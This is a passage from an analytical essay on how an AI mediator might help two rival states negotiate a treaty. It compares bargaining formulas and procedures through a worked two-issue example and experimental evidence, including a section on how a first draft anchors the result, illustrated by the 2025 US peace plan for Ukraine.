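So the draft should move towards A on access and towards B on the ceiling, by about 7 percentage points on the ceiling for every 10 on access. With a change of that size, A gains 6 points on access and loses 2.8 on the ceiling, a net gain of 3.2. B loses 2 points on access and gains 5.6 on the ceiling, a net gain of 3.6.

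The mediator now asks how far to go. Both states keep gaining along this line, so both want to continue until access reaches A's full wish. By then the ceiling has moved about 35 points towards B, leaving A with 15% of its wish there. The new draft is worth about (66,68), which is on the frontier. If the two sides preferred different stopping points, the mediator could stop at the nearer one, since both would still be gaining up to there.

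The mediator then asks again and finds no further trade that both states would accept. The states want opposite things on the ceiling. If A gave back some access, B would have to concede something on the ceiling in return, and would lose more from that than it gained from the access.

#### What the method guarantees

The rule has a built-in fairness principle, which is that each side's score rises at the same fraction of its best rate. A side's best rate is how fast its score would rise if the draft moved the same distance straight in its favourite direction. The fraction is cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two arrows. The angle is about 138 degrees here, so each state improves at 36% of its best rate. This resembles the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, except that the equal fraction applies only to the next step, and nobody has fixed where the steps will end.

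Because cos(θ/2) is positive unless the arrows point in exactly opposite directions, a small enough step along the combined direction helps both sides whenever any step can, provided that the draft isn't already at the limit of an issue. Vo and Padgham doubt that the combined direction is safe for both sides when the angle is more than 90 degrees, so they switch to a rule that improves one side's position while holding the other's constant. But the danger is taking too long a step when the scores curve, and the second set of questions guards against that.

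If every issue is still short of its limits, the method stops when the two arrows point in exactly opposite directions. If an issue has reached a limit, the method should stop when every change that would help both sides would take the draft outside the permitted range, as happened at (66,68).

Ehtamo and colleagues claim that the 1999 procedure produces efficient agreements under fairly general assumptions. Vo and Padgham report a more limited proof for the method extended to several parties. If the drafts stay away from the limits of the issues, they converge on an agreement that is weakly efficient, meaning that no other agreement is better for both sides. Such an agreement can still leave room for a change that would help A without hurting B. The proof also doesn't cover the example, because the example's whole frontier lies at the limits of one issue or the other.

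Some treaty clauses are either in or out, so a draft can't move towards them gradually. Vo and Padgham settle these clauses first, by asking both sides for their scores and maximising something like the Nash product. A mediator that did this would be using a formula to decide part of the treaty. A purist could instead leave the yes-or-no clauses to criticism in words, but the guarantee would then not cover them.

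The most obvious problem with the case for procedure is that a flawless process can end at (50,50). The method of improving directions answers this, because it lets the mediator lead the two states away from that point without choosing a point on the frontier for them. Gupta and colleagues proved that questions about direction can't always locate the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but that isn't a drawback for a mediator that isn't trying to find either.

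### Alternating drafts

Alternating drafts leave the mediator even less to do, because the states write every draft themselves. Economists have studied a simplified version since Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two people take turns proposing how to divide something. Two states negotiating a treaty would have to agree on a few rules before either proposed a draft.

The first is who opens, which a coin toss would settle. The states could also give the AI sealed opening drafts, which it releases to both at the same moment before tossing a coin to decide who answers first.

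Each draft must be a complete treaty, and the side that answers may change any clause, including one it left alone in earlier rounds. Nothing is agreed until one side accepts a whole draft. Locking clauses one at a time prevents trades between them, though delegations often prefer it because it feels like progress. If A and B lock access at the halfway point, they can no longer reach (60,80), and the only efficient settlement left gives B everything it wants on the ceiling.

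The exchange ends when one side accepts the other's latest draft word for word, when one side withdraws, or when the agreed time runs out. If both states know that B will propose the last draft, B can wait and then offer A barely more than A would get without a deal. To prevent this, the states might let the AI draw the closing date at random.

A mediator that only runs the procedure acts as a clerk who keeps the record, enforces the order of proceedings and passes on messages. An AI could also reject a draft with a missing clause, list every change from the previous draft and check that the two language versions match. It would not evaluate the terms, which would leave little room for the hidden agenda a government might fear in the software.

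The drawback of only running a fair procedure is that nobody is looking for joint gains. In the Helsinki experiment by Korhonen and colleagues, pairs of students received four drafts from a mediator and could then continue by offer and counteroffer. The last draft was efficient, meaning that it could not be improved for both sides. Thirteen of the twenty pairs settled on something else, and nine of those thirteen chose terms that both could have improved on. This does not establish the paper's conclusion that unaided pairs have less than an even chance of an efficient deal, because the paper misreads its own test. Its p-value of 0.046 is the chance of ten or more inefficient deals out of thirteen if each pair had an even chance, and the chance of nine or more is 0.13. Even so, most of the pairs that left the efficient draft ended up with an inefficient deal.

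### What the AI has to know

The procedures require much less information from the states than a formula does. *Mediation with incomplete information* describes a common assumption in the literature, that the mediator knows how both parties value every possible agreement and can therefore calculate the efficient ones and suggest one. A mediator that uses a formula needs to know nearly that much.

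| Design | What the AI learns about each side | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | A score for every possible treaty and for having no treaty | Very little |
| Improving directions | Which way the side would move the current draft, and how far | The fallback, and how strongly the side feels |
| Single negotiating text | Its objections and the reasons for them, in words | Any scores, and the fallback |
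| Alternating drafts | The drafts it tables | Everything else |

The most important consideration is each state's fallback, the value to it of having no treaty, which depends on things like how its weapons programmes are going and whether it expects to win a war. A mediator that uses a formula needs this value as a number, and a state gets better terms by overstating it. Under any of the procedures, each government privately compares the final draft with its fallback and accepts or rejects it, so the AI never has to ask for the number, although a state can still bluff when it criticises a draft.

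States also have reason to hide their priorities. Vo and Padgham give the example of a laptop buyer who wants an extended warranty above all. If he says so, the dealer will charge him for it. Similarly, B cares little about access but would like A to think that conceding it is a great sacrifice. A mediator that hears both sides in confidence can find the trade without exposing either of them, whether it uses a formula or a procedure, but a procedural mediator holds less information that a spy could steal.

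How much less the mediator learns depends on the treaty. In the two-issue example, the method of improving directions keeps almost nothing private. Once A reveals that it wants to move three steps on access for every two on the ceiling, anyone who assumes that points add up in a straight line can infer its scores of 60 and 40, and only the fallback stays secret. The method keeps much more private in a treaty with 25 issues, where the value of one clause depends on others and each further concession loses more value than the last. There the mediator learns what each state wants near the drafts it has put forward, but little about what they want elsewhere.

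## The case for combining the two

A formula mediator can't proceed if the two states can't agree on a formula. A procedural mediator may leave them with a poor treaty, or with one that depends too much on the first draft. But the two designs can be combined. Raiffa proposed two ways to do this, about thirty years apart, and Gupta and colleagues recently proposed another.

### Raiffa's step-by-step solution

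Raiffa's step-by-step solution, from his early work on arbitration schemes, reaches the frontier in rounds. In each round, the mediator works out the most each side could get while the other gets only its fallback. The mediator then averages these two outcomes, which puts each side halfway between its fallback and its maximum. That average becomes the fallback for the next round. The mediator stops when neither side can gain more without pushing the other below its current fallback.

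| Round | Fallback | A's best claim | B's best claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | (100,0) | (0,100) | (50,50) |
| 2 | (50,50) | (75,50) | (50,83.3) | (62.5,66.7) |
| 3 | (62.5,66.7) | (66.7,66.7) | (62.5,75) | (64.6,70.8) |

The third average lies on the frontier, so the mediator proposes it. A gets everything it wants on access, and the ceiling moves about 11% of the way towards what A wants. The result falls between the Nash solution, (60,80), which B prefers, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (66.7,66.7), which A prefers. A gets 2.1 points less than under the solution it prefers, and B gets 9.2 points less.

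Each round offers the states the equivalent of a fair coin toss. If they tossed a coin in the first round for the right to dictate the whole treaty, each would have an even chance of 100 points or nothing. That chance is worth 50 points to each state, provided that the scores come from questions about gambles. The second round does the same with the gains still available beyond (50,50), and so on.

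Raiffa's rule also copes better with the two changes for which the other formulas gave poor results. With the new monitoring device, B lost ten points under the Nash solution but gains one under Raiffa's rule, where the rounds end at about (72.1, 71.9). With the technical limit on the ceiling, A lost almost ten points under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but loses only about four under Raiffa's rule, where the rounds end at about (60.7, 78.5). Both cases are variations on one invented treaty, and other examples might be less favorable to the rule.

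#### Support from game theory

Bargaining against a deadline produces the same numbers without anyone computing them. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides which state proposes a treaty, the other state accepts or refuses, and each knows the other's scores. In the last round, a state will accept anything no worse than no treaty, so the proposer takes everything and each state can expect 50 points before the toss. Neither state will therefore accept less than 50 points in the round before. In that round, A would propose (75,50) and B would propose (50,83.3), which average (62.5,66.7). One round earlier, the average is (64.6,70.8). If the talks have four rounds or more, whoever wins the first toss has to propose exactly that treaty, since the other state would refuse anything less.

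Imai and Salonen (2011), in *A Characterization of a Limit Solution for Finite Horizon Bargaining Problems*, analysed a game of this kind with more and more rounds before a fixed deadline. The outcome is close to Raiffa's when the deadline is near, and approaches a Nash solution adjusted for each side's impatience as the deadline moves further away. So if B asks why it should accept Raiffa's rule, the mediator can answer that B could expect about the same from haggling on equal terms under a tight deadline.

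Game theorists have also derived the rule from axioms, as Nash did with his. The main idea is that treating an interim agreement as the new fallback shouldn't change the final result. Trockel (2014) corrected part of this work in *Robustness of intermediate agreements for the discrete Raiffa solution*, which gave a counterexample to a proposition that Anbarci and Sun had published the year before, found a mistake in its proof and offered a modified version.

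A newer rule starts at the same midpoint but divides the remaining gains equally. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, derive it from five axioms that they call classical and uncontroversial, including that each side should get at least half of its best hope. In the example, the rule gives (66.7,66.7), the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But dividing gains equally requires both sides' scores to be in the same unit. If B multiplied all its scores by ten, the rule would choose a treaty worth only about 52 of B's original points.

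The main weakness of Raiffa's rule is that it needs the same inputs as any other formula, including a number for each state's fallback. If A falsely convinced the mediator that it would have 30 points without a treaty, the rounds would end at about (71.3, 57.5). A would gain 6.7 points from the lie and B would lose 13.3. Under the Nash solution, A would gain 5.

The rule also treats each average as a fallback, although neither state has signed it. A state that dislikes the final proposal can still go back to having no treaty, regardless of the (62.5,66.7) in the table. Raiffa's other proposal avoids this problem by having the states sign an agreement first.

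### Improving a deal the states have already made

In *Post-settlement settlements*, Raiffa (1985) suggested that negotiators who have reached a deal pause before putting it into practice and ask each other whether they could improve it. Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* that parties usually skip this step. Two states could take it with an AI mediator.

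1. They negotiate a treaty in whatever way they like, perhaps with a procedural mediator, and sign it.
2. Each state privately tells the mediator how it values the possible changes.
3. The mediator uses a formula to compute a treaty that both should prefer to the signed one.
4. Each state privately accepts or refuses. If either refuses, the signed treaty stands.

If the improvement fails, each state falls back on the signed treaty, so neither can lose from the second stage unless it misjudges its own interests. The mediator also no longer has to work out what would happen without a treaty.

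It also makes the choice of formula less important. If the states sign at (50,50), neither will accept fewer than 50 points, which rules out both ends of the frontier. The results of the two formulas then have less room to differ, as the table shows. The table's last row starts from (55,65), the second draft in the single-text illustration.

| Signed treaty | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Difference to B |
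|---|---|---|---|
| None | (60,80) | (66.7,66.7) | 13.3 points |
| (50,50) | (62.5,75) | (65,70) | 5 points |
| (55,65) | (61.3,77.5) | (62.5,75) | 2.5 points |

After a decent first treaty, the two governments would be arguing about a few points that both stand to gain. Raiffa's step-by-step rule gives (64.6, 70.8) starting from the even split of (50, 50). It gives the same result starting from no agreement, because the even split is its first step.

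Signing first may also make the states more candid about their priorities. Once B has a signed treaty, it can admit that it hardly cares about access without ending up with a worse treaty, though the admission might still reduce its share of the improvement or hurt it in the next negotiation.

#### Software for the second stage

Software has offered this kind of help since at least 2000. Thiessen and McMahon's *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace* describes One Accord, a system from Thiessen's company that combines procedure and computation. A human facilitator first helps the parties write a single form with blanks for the unresolved issues. Each party then privately gives the software information about its priorities by making trade-offs between pairs of issues, such as how much more subsidy would exactly make up for a longer plant closure.

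Their illustration is an invented dispute between an environmental agency and a paper mill that pollutes a river. The two agree on everything except whether the agency will guarantee a new scrubber, and neither can give way without losing face. The software looks for a package that is worth as much to each side as its own last offer. It finds one, because the last offers weren't efficient, and sends it to both. Each accepts without knowing that the other has accepted too, so neither has to be the one who gives in. The software then uses that tentative deal as the reference point and generates a package worth almost 90 points more to each side, where a point stands for $1,000.

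A formula still determines how the parties split the gain. By default, One Accord treats them equally, but they can agree beforehand to give one of them more influence. Rival states would probably insist on equal treatment.

Thiessen and McMahon report an average gain of 16% for each party in a Cornell study of a similarly complex case. That is useful, but Thiessen led both the study and the company, and a state can't tell from an average how often the second stage finds no gain.

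It may be harder to get negotiators to try the second stage. Thiessen and McMahon cite the negotiation scholar Richard Shell, who found that most people who had just finished a hard, complex deal "were tired and wanted to stop". A minister who has told parliament that the treaty is the best available also won't want to announce a better one a month later, and each side may suspect the other of wanting to reopen a clause it regrets. The states could reduce this reluctance by agreeing at the outset that the first text is provisional and that the second stage will follow automatically.

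But if everyone knows that a second stage is coming, the first treaty becomes worth fighting over. Suppose that A bargains harder and gets B to sign at (70,50). The frontier above that treaty is a single straight line, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Raiffa rules all give (72.5,55). That ends any dispute over which rule to use, but B gets far less than any of them would have given it at the start, because the second stage removes the treaty's waste without correcting its imbalance.

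The mediator doesn't necessarily need scores for this stage. *Interactive Multiple-Criteria Methods for Reaching Pareto Optimal Agreements in Negotiations* (Ehtamo and Hämäläinen, 2001) discusses two methods in which the mediator asks the parties questions. The first searches for jointly improving directions, and could start from the signed treaty as easily as from a draft. In the second, the mediator proposes constraints, such as a fixed rate at which the parties may trade one issue for another, and adjusts them until both parties choose the same agreement. Either method would let the states improve their treaty without choosing a formula, but the result would still depend on where they started.

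### Following directions to a fixed destination

Gupta and colleagues try to remove that dependence on the starting point. Their mediator learns only which way each side would move the current draft, and uses this to work toward a final agreement that is not supposed to depend on the first draft.

As the example with numbers between 0 and 1 showed, it can't always head for the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The general proof takes a bargaining problem and stretches A's scores unevenly without changing their order. If f is A's score for a draft t and h is the stretching function, the arrow for A's preferred direction changes from ∇f(t) to

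h′(f(t)) × ∇f(t)

Since h always rises, h′ is positive, so it can change the arrow's length but not its direction. The mediator sees only the direction, so it gets the same answers in both problems and must finish at the same treaty. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions usually move when one side's scores are stretched unevenly, and when they do, the mediator misses them in at least one of the two problems. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the answers would still be identical.

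The simplest rule is to move the draft along the sum of the two scaled arrows, as the method of improving directions does. Suppose the states are negotiating a single number between 0 and 1, A wants 0, B wants 1, and the first draft is 0.9. A's arrow is −1 and B's is +1. They cancel, so the draft stays at 0.9 and B gets nearly everything. Any other first draft between 0 and 1 would also stay where it started. Gupta and colleagues point out that earlier direction-based methods have the same flaw, because they look for changes that help both sides and there are none in this case. Wherever the talks begin, the result is efficient but can be very one-sided.

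#### The corrected rule

The correction is to weight each arrow by how far the draft is from that side's favourite treaty. Writing t for the current draft, u_A and u_B for the two scaled arrows, r_A and r_B for the two distances and α for a small step size, the rule is

new draft = t + α (r_A u_A + r_B u_B)

At 0.9 the draft is 0.9 away from A's favourite and 0.1 away from B's. The combined push is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and a step size of 0.1 moves the draft to 0.82. The next step takes it to about 0.76, and it gradually settles at one half, as it would from any other starting number.

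If a delegation doesn't name its favourite treaty, the mediator can find it with the same comparison questions that reveal the side's direction, by following that direction until the side wants no further change.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the weighted arrows cancel wherever this process can stop, so no small change there would help both sides at once. They also prove that the treaty is fully efficient if each side's dislike of a draft grows smoothly and ever more steeply as the draft moves away from that side's favourite. Stretching a side's scores or swapping the names of the sides doesn't change the result. If there is only one possible stopping point, the method also meets Nash's condition on irrelevant alternatives. If there are several, the first draft may decide which one the states reach.

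They also claim that the process always ends up at such a point, given three further assumptions. Each side's dislike must curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, but not too sharply, and the mediator's steps must shrink at a suitable rate. But the printed proof has a gap. It relies on the combined push getting steadily weaker, which requires an inequality to hold for changes to the draft in every direction. The proof checks only changes along a side's preferred direction and at right angles to it. In directions between these, the inequality can fail, and the push can grow for a while if one side is far more sensitive to one issue than to another. The claim may well be true, but this proof doesn't establish it.

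The assumptions also exclude the two-issue example, where each state's points are linear in the issues and the frontier lies at the issues' limits. The example still shows what a state can lose under the correction. The method of improving directions stopped at (66,68) because no further change would have helped both states. A mediator using the corrected rule would continue. Access is already at its limit, but B's weighted pull on the ceiling is about twice A's, so the ceiling would keep moving until it reached B's preferred level and the treaty was worth (60,80). A would then have six points fewer than in an earlier draft.

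This makes the corrected rule more like a formula than it looks. Under the method of improving directions, each state can check every step against its own interests and will always want to take it. The corrected rule may require a state to accept steps that hurt it, because the rule steers the talks toward a particular outcome. A delegation that saw its position worsen might well leave early, so the mediator would do better to show only the final draft.

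The most serious weakness is that the mediator has to decide how to measure the distance between two treaties. Suppose only the ceiling on computing power is still open, and A wants 1 unit and B wants 100. The corrected rule settles halfway between them, which is 50.5 units on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale, which engineers often prefer for computing power, halfway is 10 units. The rule does not determine which scale to use, but A would prefer the logarithmic one and B the ordinary one.

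This rule also lets a state gain by lying about its favourite treaty. If A wants 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1 and B wants 1, honest answers lead to 0.65. If A claims to want 0, the result is 0.5, which is closer to what A wants.

#### What the two experiments tested

Both of the paper's experiments are computer simulations with no human negotiators. In one, ten agents had to arrange themselves on a plane, and each wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group of five and away from the other group. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky methods had full access to the agents' scores, while the direction-based method had access only to directions. All three produced reasonable formations. Squaring one group's scores while keeping their signs shifted the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formations in that group's favour, but not the direction-based one. The theory already guarantees that the direction-based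 formation won't shift. The more informative finding is that the method converged even though the agents' scores broke the assumptions behind the convergence claim.

The other experiment tested whether answers to simple comparisons can replace exact knowledge of the directions. A mediator divided a shared fund among 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks on behalf of ten simulated investors, whose preferences came from historical share prices and a randomly chosen attitude to risk. In each of 100 scenarios for each number of stocks, it asked every investor between 1 and 10,000 questions before each step. The results came closer to those from exact directions as the mediator asked more questions, and were worse with more stocks. Even when it asked fewer questions than there were stocks, the typical portfolio ended closer to the exact answer than the starting portfolio was.

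That is a weak test, since a portfolio that had barely moved in the right direction would pass it. The method also requires too many questions. The simulations ran for up to 1,000 steps, so each investor could face ten million questions at the highest setting. No delegation could answer that many, so an AI mediator would have to build a model of each state's preferences and put most of the questions to the model. The mediator would then hold much of the information that the method was meant to leave with the states.

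## How much the mediator's own choices decide the result

Before a mediator can treat A and B alike, someone has to choose the formula, the first draft of the single negotiating text, or the side that opens when drafts alternate, depending on the procedure. In the two-issue example, we can calculate how many points depend on each choice.

### Choosing the formula

Replacing the Nash solution with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves the proposal from (60,80) to (66.7,66.7). A gains 6.7 points and B loses 13.3, so each government will tend to be more convinced by the axioms that favour it. A can argue that a state's share ought to reflect what it could have hoped for, and B can argue that treaties nobody chose shouldn't matter. Both arguments have some merit, and the theory can't settle the matter because each set of axioms leads to its own formula.

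The states could bargain over the formula itself. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (Van Damme, 1986) models such a contest. Each side names a formula and claims the points that formula would give it. If no agreement can satisfy both claims, the sides discard every agreement that gives either of them more than it claimed and apply their formulas again to what remains.

Suppose A names the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula and B names the Nash formula. A claims 66.7 points and B claims 80, but no treaty gives both sides what they claim. They then discard every treaty worth more than 66.7 to A or more than 80 to B. The most A can get is now 66.7, and its own formula gives it only 62.5. B's formula still gives A 60 and B 80, because none of the discarded treaties was its solution. In later rounds B keeps claiming 80, while A's claim falls to 61.0, then 60.4, and continues towards the 60 that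 B's formula gives it.

If B names the Nash solution, A can't do better by naming another formula. B keeps claiming 80 as long as (60,80) remains possible, and no treaty worth 80 to B is worth more than 60 to A. A can rule out (60,80) only by claiming less than 60 for itself. By the same reasoning, B can't do better by naming another formula if A names Nash. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* shows that only the Nash solution is in equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both sides name it, neither wants to switch. The result assumes that the sides may name only formulas that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity requires that a side never loses because its opponent has become more afraid of risk.

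The contest can also waste points. If A named Nash and B named Kalai–Smorodinsky, their claims would be 60 and 66.7 respectively, which are compatible. Granting both would leave B with 13.3 points fewer than it could have had, without giving A any more. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that the original mechanism isn't always efficient and proposed a modified version that leads to the same conclusions.

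A still has a reasonable objection. The contest resolves disagreements by deleting options and asking again, and the Nash solution is the formula whose result stays the same when options it didn't choose are deleted. A state that rejects this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, has no reason to accept a contest built around deletions, so the states would end up arguing about which contest to use. Both states would also have to apply their formulas to the same scores, and rivals may not want to share theirs.

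#### What bargainers treat as fair

Experiments suggest that people care about something both formulas leave out by design. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which pairs of students bargained face to face. Ten pairs had to divide a dollar, with one player limited to 60 cents. All ten split it evenly, as the Nash solution predicts. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the restricted player 37.5 cents, so this result supports B.

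Ten other pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would both give each player 30 chips. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each took home 40 cents. Both solutions are scale-invariant, so doubling the value of one player's chips doesn't change the division, but the students could see the money and compared what each would get.

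In a 1979 experiment, Roth and Malouf varied what players knew about each other's prizes. Pairs of students at separate computer terminals divided lottery tickets, and each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a personal prize. In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When each player knew only their own prize, the pairs split the tickets almost evenly. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 percentage points more of the tickets on average.

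Their 1982 experiment also used chips. When one player's chips were worth three times as much and both players knew it, 37 of the 41 efficient agreements fell between equal chips and equal money. In some games, each extra chip for one player also meant two fewer for the other, so a scale-invariant formula would have given the players 75 and 37.5 chips. Players who didn't know the value of each other's chips still mostly agreed on 50 each. They seem to have equalised the quantity they could both see.

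But they didn't always insist on equality. In a further game, the most a pair could agree on was a 60% chance of a prize for one player and a 30% chance for the other. Of the 19 pairs, 17 chose this split over 30% each, which would have been equal but wasteful.

An AI mediator can make a formula look fair or unfair by how it displays the result. If it shows both delegations a table of points, (66.7,66.7) looks even and (60,80) looks like a win for B. If it shows how much of what each state wanted it got on each issue, (60,80) looks like a clean swap in which each side gets everything on the issue it cares about most, while under (66.7,66.7) B seems to give up a little extra. The subjects were students playing for a few dollars, and ministers may be harder to sway, but ministers have to explain treaties to people who will look at the table for about a minute.

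The result also depends on who sees the scores. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, summarises an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. The terms depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Talks failed most often, in a third of cases, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the players had not been publicly told who knew what.

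#### An objection to both formulas

Peitler criticises both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose A and B both want to host the inspectorate, which can only go to one capital. Both solutions select a fair coin toss. But on the standard theory of rational choice, the value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, so it can't exceed the best of them. A rational arbitrator therefore can't think the coin toss is better than giving the inspectorate to A and also better than giving it to B.

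Peitler proposes the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales each side's scores so that the fallback counts as 0 and the best the side could hope for counts as 1, then picks the agreement with the highest total. In the two-issue example that is (60,80), with a total of 1.4 compared with 1.33 at (66.7,66.7). This gives B another argument for the treaty it already preferred.

The objection doesn't apply to the example, where the states can settle each issue at any point in its range. Peitler notes that his central axiom has no effect when the set of possible agreements already includes every mixture. His own rule also leaves a lot undecided. If the ceiling were the only issue, every ceiling would give a total of 1, and whoever breaks ties would choose. He thinks fairness means giving each side equal consideration, which doesn't require equal results. But he accepts that people may value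 a public coin toss because it treats them alike, and rival states probably would too.

### Choosing the first draft

The two main formulas differ by 6.7 points for A, but the choice of a first draft can make a much larger difference. If every revision of a single negotiating text must benefit both sides, neither side can end up with less than the first draft gave it.

Suppose one first draft moves access 80% of the way to A's wish and the ceiling 70% of the way, which is worth 76 to A and 28 to B. Its mirror image moves them 20% and 30% of the way and is worth 24 to A and 72 to B. For each draft, the table gives the two ends of the part of the frontier that revisions can reach, and the point where the method of improving directions stops when the mediator follows the same fixed rule every time.

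| First draft | Best reachable result for B | Best reachable result for A | Where improving directions stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50,50) | (50,83.3) | (75,50) | (66,68) |
| (76,28) | (76,48) | (86,28) | (82,35) |
| (24,72) | (24,92) | (64,72) | (38,87) |

A's worst possible outcome from (76,28) is 12 points better than its best possible outcome from (24,72). From (76,28), the states can't reach the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or any point between them.

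A more wasteful first draft leaves more room for revisions to change the result. From the worst swap, (40,20), they could lead anywhere from (40,86.7) to (90,20). This is a reason to start with an unattractive text, as Korhonen and colleagues recommend, but doing so only moves the mediator's influence to a later stage, because the mediator also writes the revisions.

#### How strongly drafts pull negotiators

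Korhonen and colleagues wanted to know whether negotiators would correct a draft that favoured one side if they were free to depart from it. In their Helsinki experiment, forty business students played labour and management and negotiated wages, holidays, job security and fringe benefits. The experimenters gave each student a private table of points. They also wrote the mediator's drafts in advance, making each one better for both sides than the last, and pairs could keep bargaining after the fourth.

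There were five sequences of drafts. One was neutral throughout. Two were tilted throughout, one towards labour and the other towards management. The remaining two began with the same tilts, but later drafts corrected them. The neutral and corrected sequences all ended on a draft worth 103 points to each side. The sequence that stayed tilted towards labour ended on a draft worth 124 points to labour and 64 to management, and the one that stayed tilted towards management ended on a draft worth 62 to labour and 126 to management.

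Eight pairs of students received drafts that stayed tilted, and seven settled in favour of the side the drafts favoured. If the drafts had no influence and each direction were equally likely, seven or more out of eight would do so about 3.5% of the time. But all eight pairs moved from the fourth draft towards balance, and one went past it. On average, labour finished with 107 points after drafts that favoured it and 90 after drafts that favoured management, a gap of 17 points compared with 62 between the drafts. For management the gap was about 24, so roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the tilt remained in the settlements.

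In the second experiment, in New Mexico, 21 pairs of students negotiated the salary, commission, holiday and travel expenses for a temporary job in Europe. This time the students used their own values. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on a computer, such as whether a salary rise mattered more than an extra week off, and the experimenters built the drafts from the answers. They used only the neutral sequence and the two that stayed tilted. Of the 15 pairs with tilted drafts, 14 reached agreements that favoured the same side as the drafts, and 13 of the 15 reduced the tilt to some extent.

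Noticing the tilt didn't seem to help. Of the thirty students with tilted drafts, 21 correctly identified the favoured side, but Korhonen and colleagues found no significant effect of these perceptions on the final terms. Most of the students with neutral drafts also saw a tilt, so a complaint of bias is almost no evidence that a mediator's draft is biased.

Korhonen and colleagues conclude that the starting position matters unless later drafts compensate for it. The Helsinki pairs whose drafts began tilted and were then corrected ended close to the neutral pairs, so the experiments show the influence of the whole sequence of drafts, and perhaps mostly of the last one. This fits the researchers' explanation that the favoured side had no reason to give much back once the last Helsinki draft had reached the frontier. They also suspect that students deferred to a mediator's text. These drafts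 were fixed in advance, whereas a real mediator would have listened to criticism before revising, and it's hard to know whether listening would have weakened or strengthened the drafts' influence.

#### The 28-point plan for Ukraine

A government that expects much of the first draft to survive has good reason to want to write it. In November 2025 the United States presented Ukraine with a 28-point plan to end its war with Russia. *Secret U.S.-Russia talks led to plan that blindsided Ukraine* (Drozdiak, Nardelli and Parker, 2025) reports that the American envoy Steve Witkoff and the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev put the plan together at an October meeting in Miami without consulting Ukraine or its allies. It would have required Ukraine to give up large areas of land, cut its army and stay out of NATO permanently. Some of its sentences read like direct translations from Russian.

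*US peace plan for Ukraine drew from Russian document, sources say* (Slattery and Banco, 2025) cites three unnamed sources who said that a key input to the plan was a Russian "non-paper", an unofficial document that Moscow gave senior US officials in mid-October. Babel's *First version of the US peace plan was based on Russian document* describes a transcript, published by Bloomberg, in which Dmitriev and the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov discuss giving the Americans a paper whose position the Americans would then present as their own.

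The Americans disputed this account of the plan's origins. Republican senator Mike Rounds said Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told him it was a Russian proposal. Rubio then wrote that the United States had authored the plan with input from Russia and Ukraine, and the White House and State Department denied that he had called it a Russian wish list.

Like the students, Ukraine won some of it back. Slattery and Banco cite a report that nine of the 28 points disappeared after talks between American and Ukrainian officials, and the US delegation in Geneva agreed to remove or soften some of the most pro-Russian parts. Ukrainian officials then supported the revised framework, but wanted the two presidents to meet to settle the most sensitive questions, including territory. Nobody can say how much the starting text helped Russia, because the talks can't be rerun from a neutral one. The plan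 also came with a threat to cut military assistance, which probably mattered more than its wording.

AI makes it easier to write a text like this. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* quotes Dmitriev recommending that negotiators show a draft agreement to an AI and ask how it can "better reflect Russia's stance". He did not say whether he had done so, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. An AI mediator that accepted one delegation's draft as its starting point would pass on whatever that delegation's AI had built into it. The simplest protection is to bar the mediator from accepting text from either side until both have received the mediator's first draft.

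### Choosing who opens

Even when the states take turns writing drafts, someone has to decide which state goes first and how long the other has to respond. Rubinstein's model shows how much each state gains or loses from these choices when both know each other's scores and calculate perfectly.

In the model, delay is costly and the talks have no deadline. Suppose that each round of delay takes a tenth off the value of a treaty to both sides, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. If B refuses A's draft, B tables its own draft in the next round, and whatever B gets then is worth only 90% as much to it now. A therefore has to offer B exactly that much, and B has to do the same for A when it is B's turn. Writing (a₁,b₁) for the treaty A proposes and (a₂,b₂) for the one B proposes,

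b₁ = 0.9 × b₂

a₂ = 0.9 × a₁

Both treaties lie on the frontier, since neither state gains by proposing a wasteful one. A's proposal is on the steeper stretch, where b₁ = 200 − 2a₁. B's is on the flatter stretch, where b₂ = 100 − a₂/3, which is the same as 100 − 0.3a₁. Putting these into the first equation gives

200 − 2a₁ = 0.9 × (100 − 0.3a₁)

so a₁ = 63.6. The states sign at (63.6,72.8) if A opens and at (57.2,80.9) if B opens, and in both cases the other state accepts at once. Opening is worth 6.4 points to A and 8.1 points to B.

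Rubinstein proved that no other expectations are possible, so B can't, for example, be known for never accepting less than 78. The example shows why. A can never get more than 100 points. If B opens and offers A 90, A will accept, because waiting a round can't bring it anything worth more than 90 today. That offer leaves B with 20 points, so B can count on at least 20 when it opens. When A opens, B will therefore refuse anything below 90% of 20, so A can't get more than 91. Repeating the argument from 91 lowers the limit to 83.7, then 77.8, and so on. A similar argument from the other side shows that A can secure at least 30 points when it opens, then 54.3, then 62.3. The two sequences converge on 63.6.

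#### The link to the Nash solution

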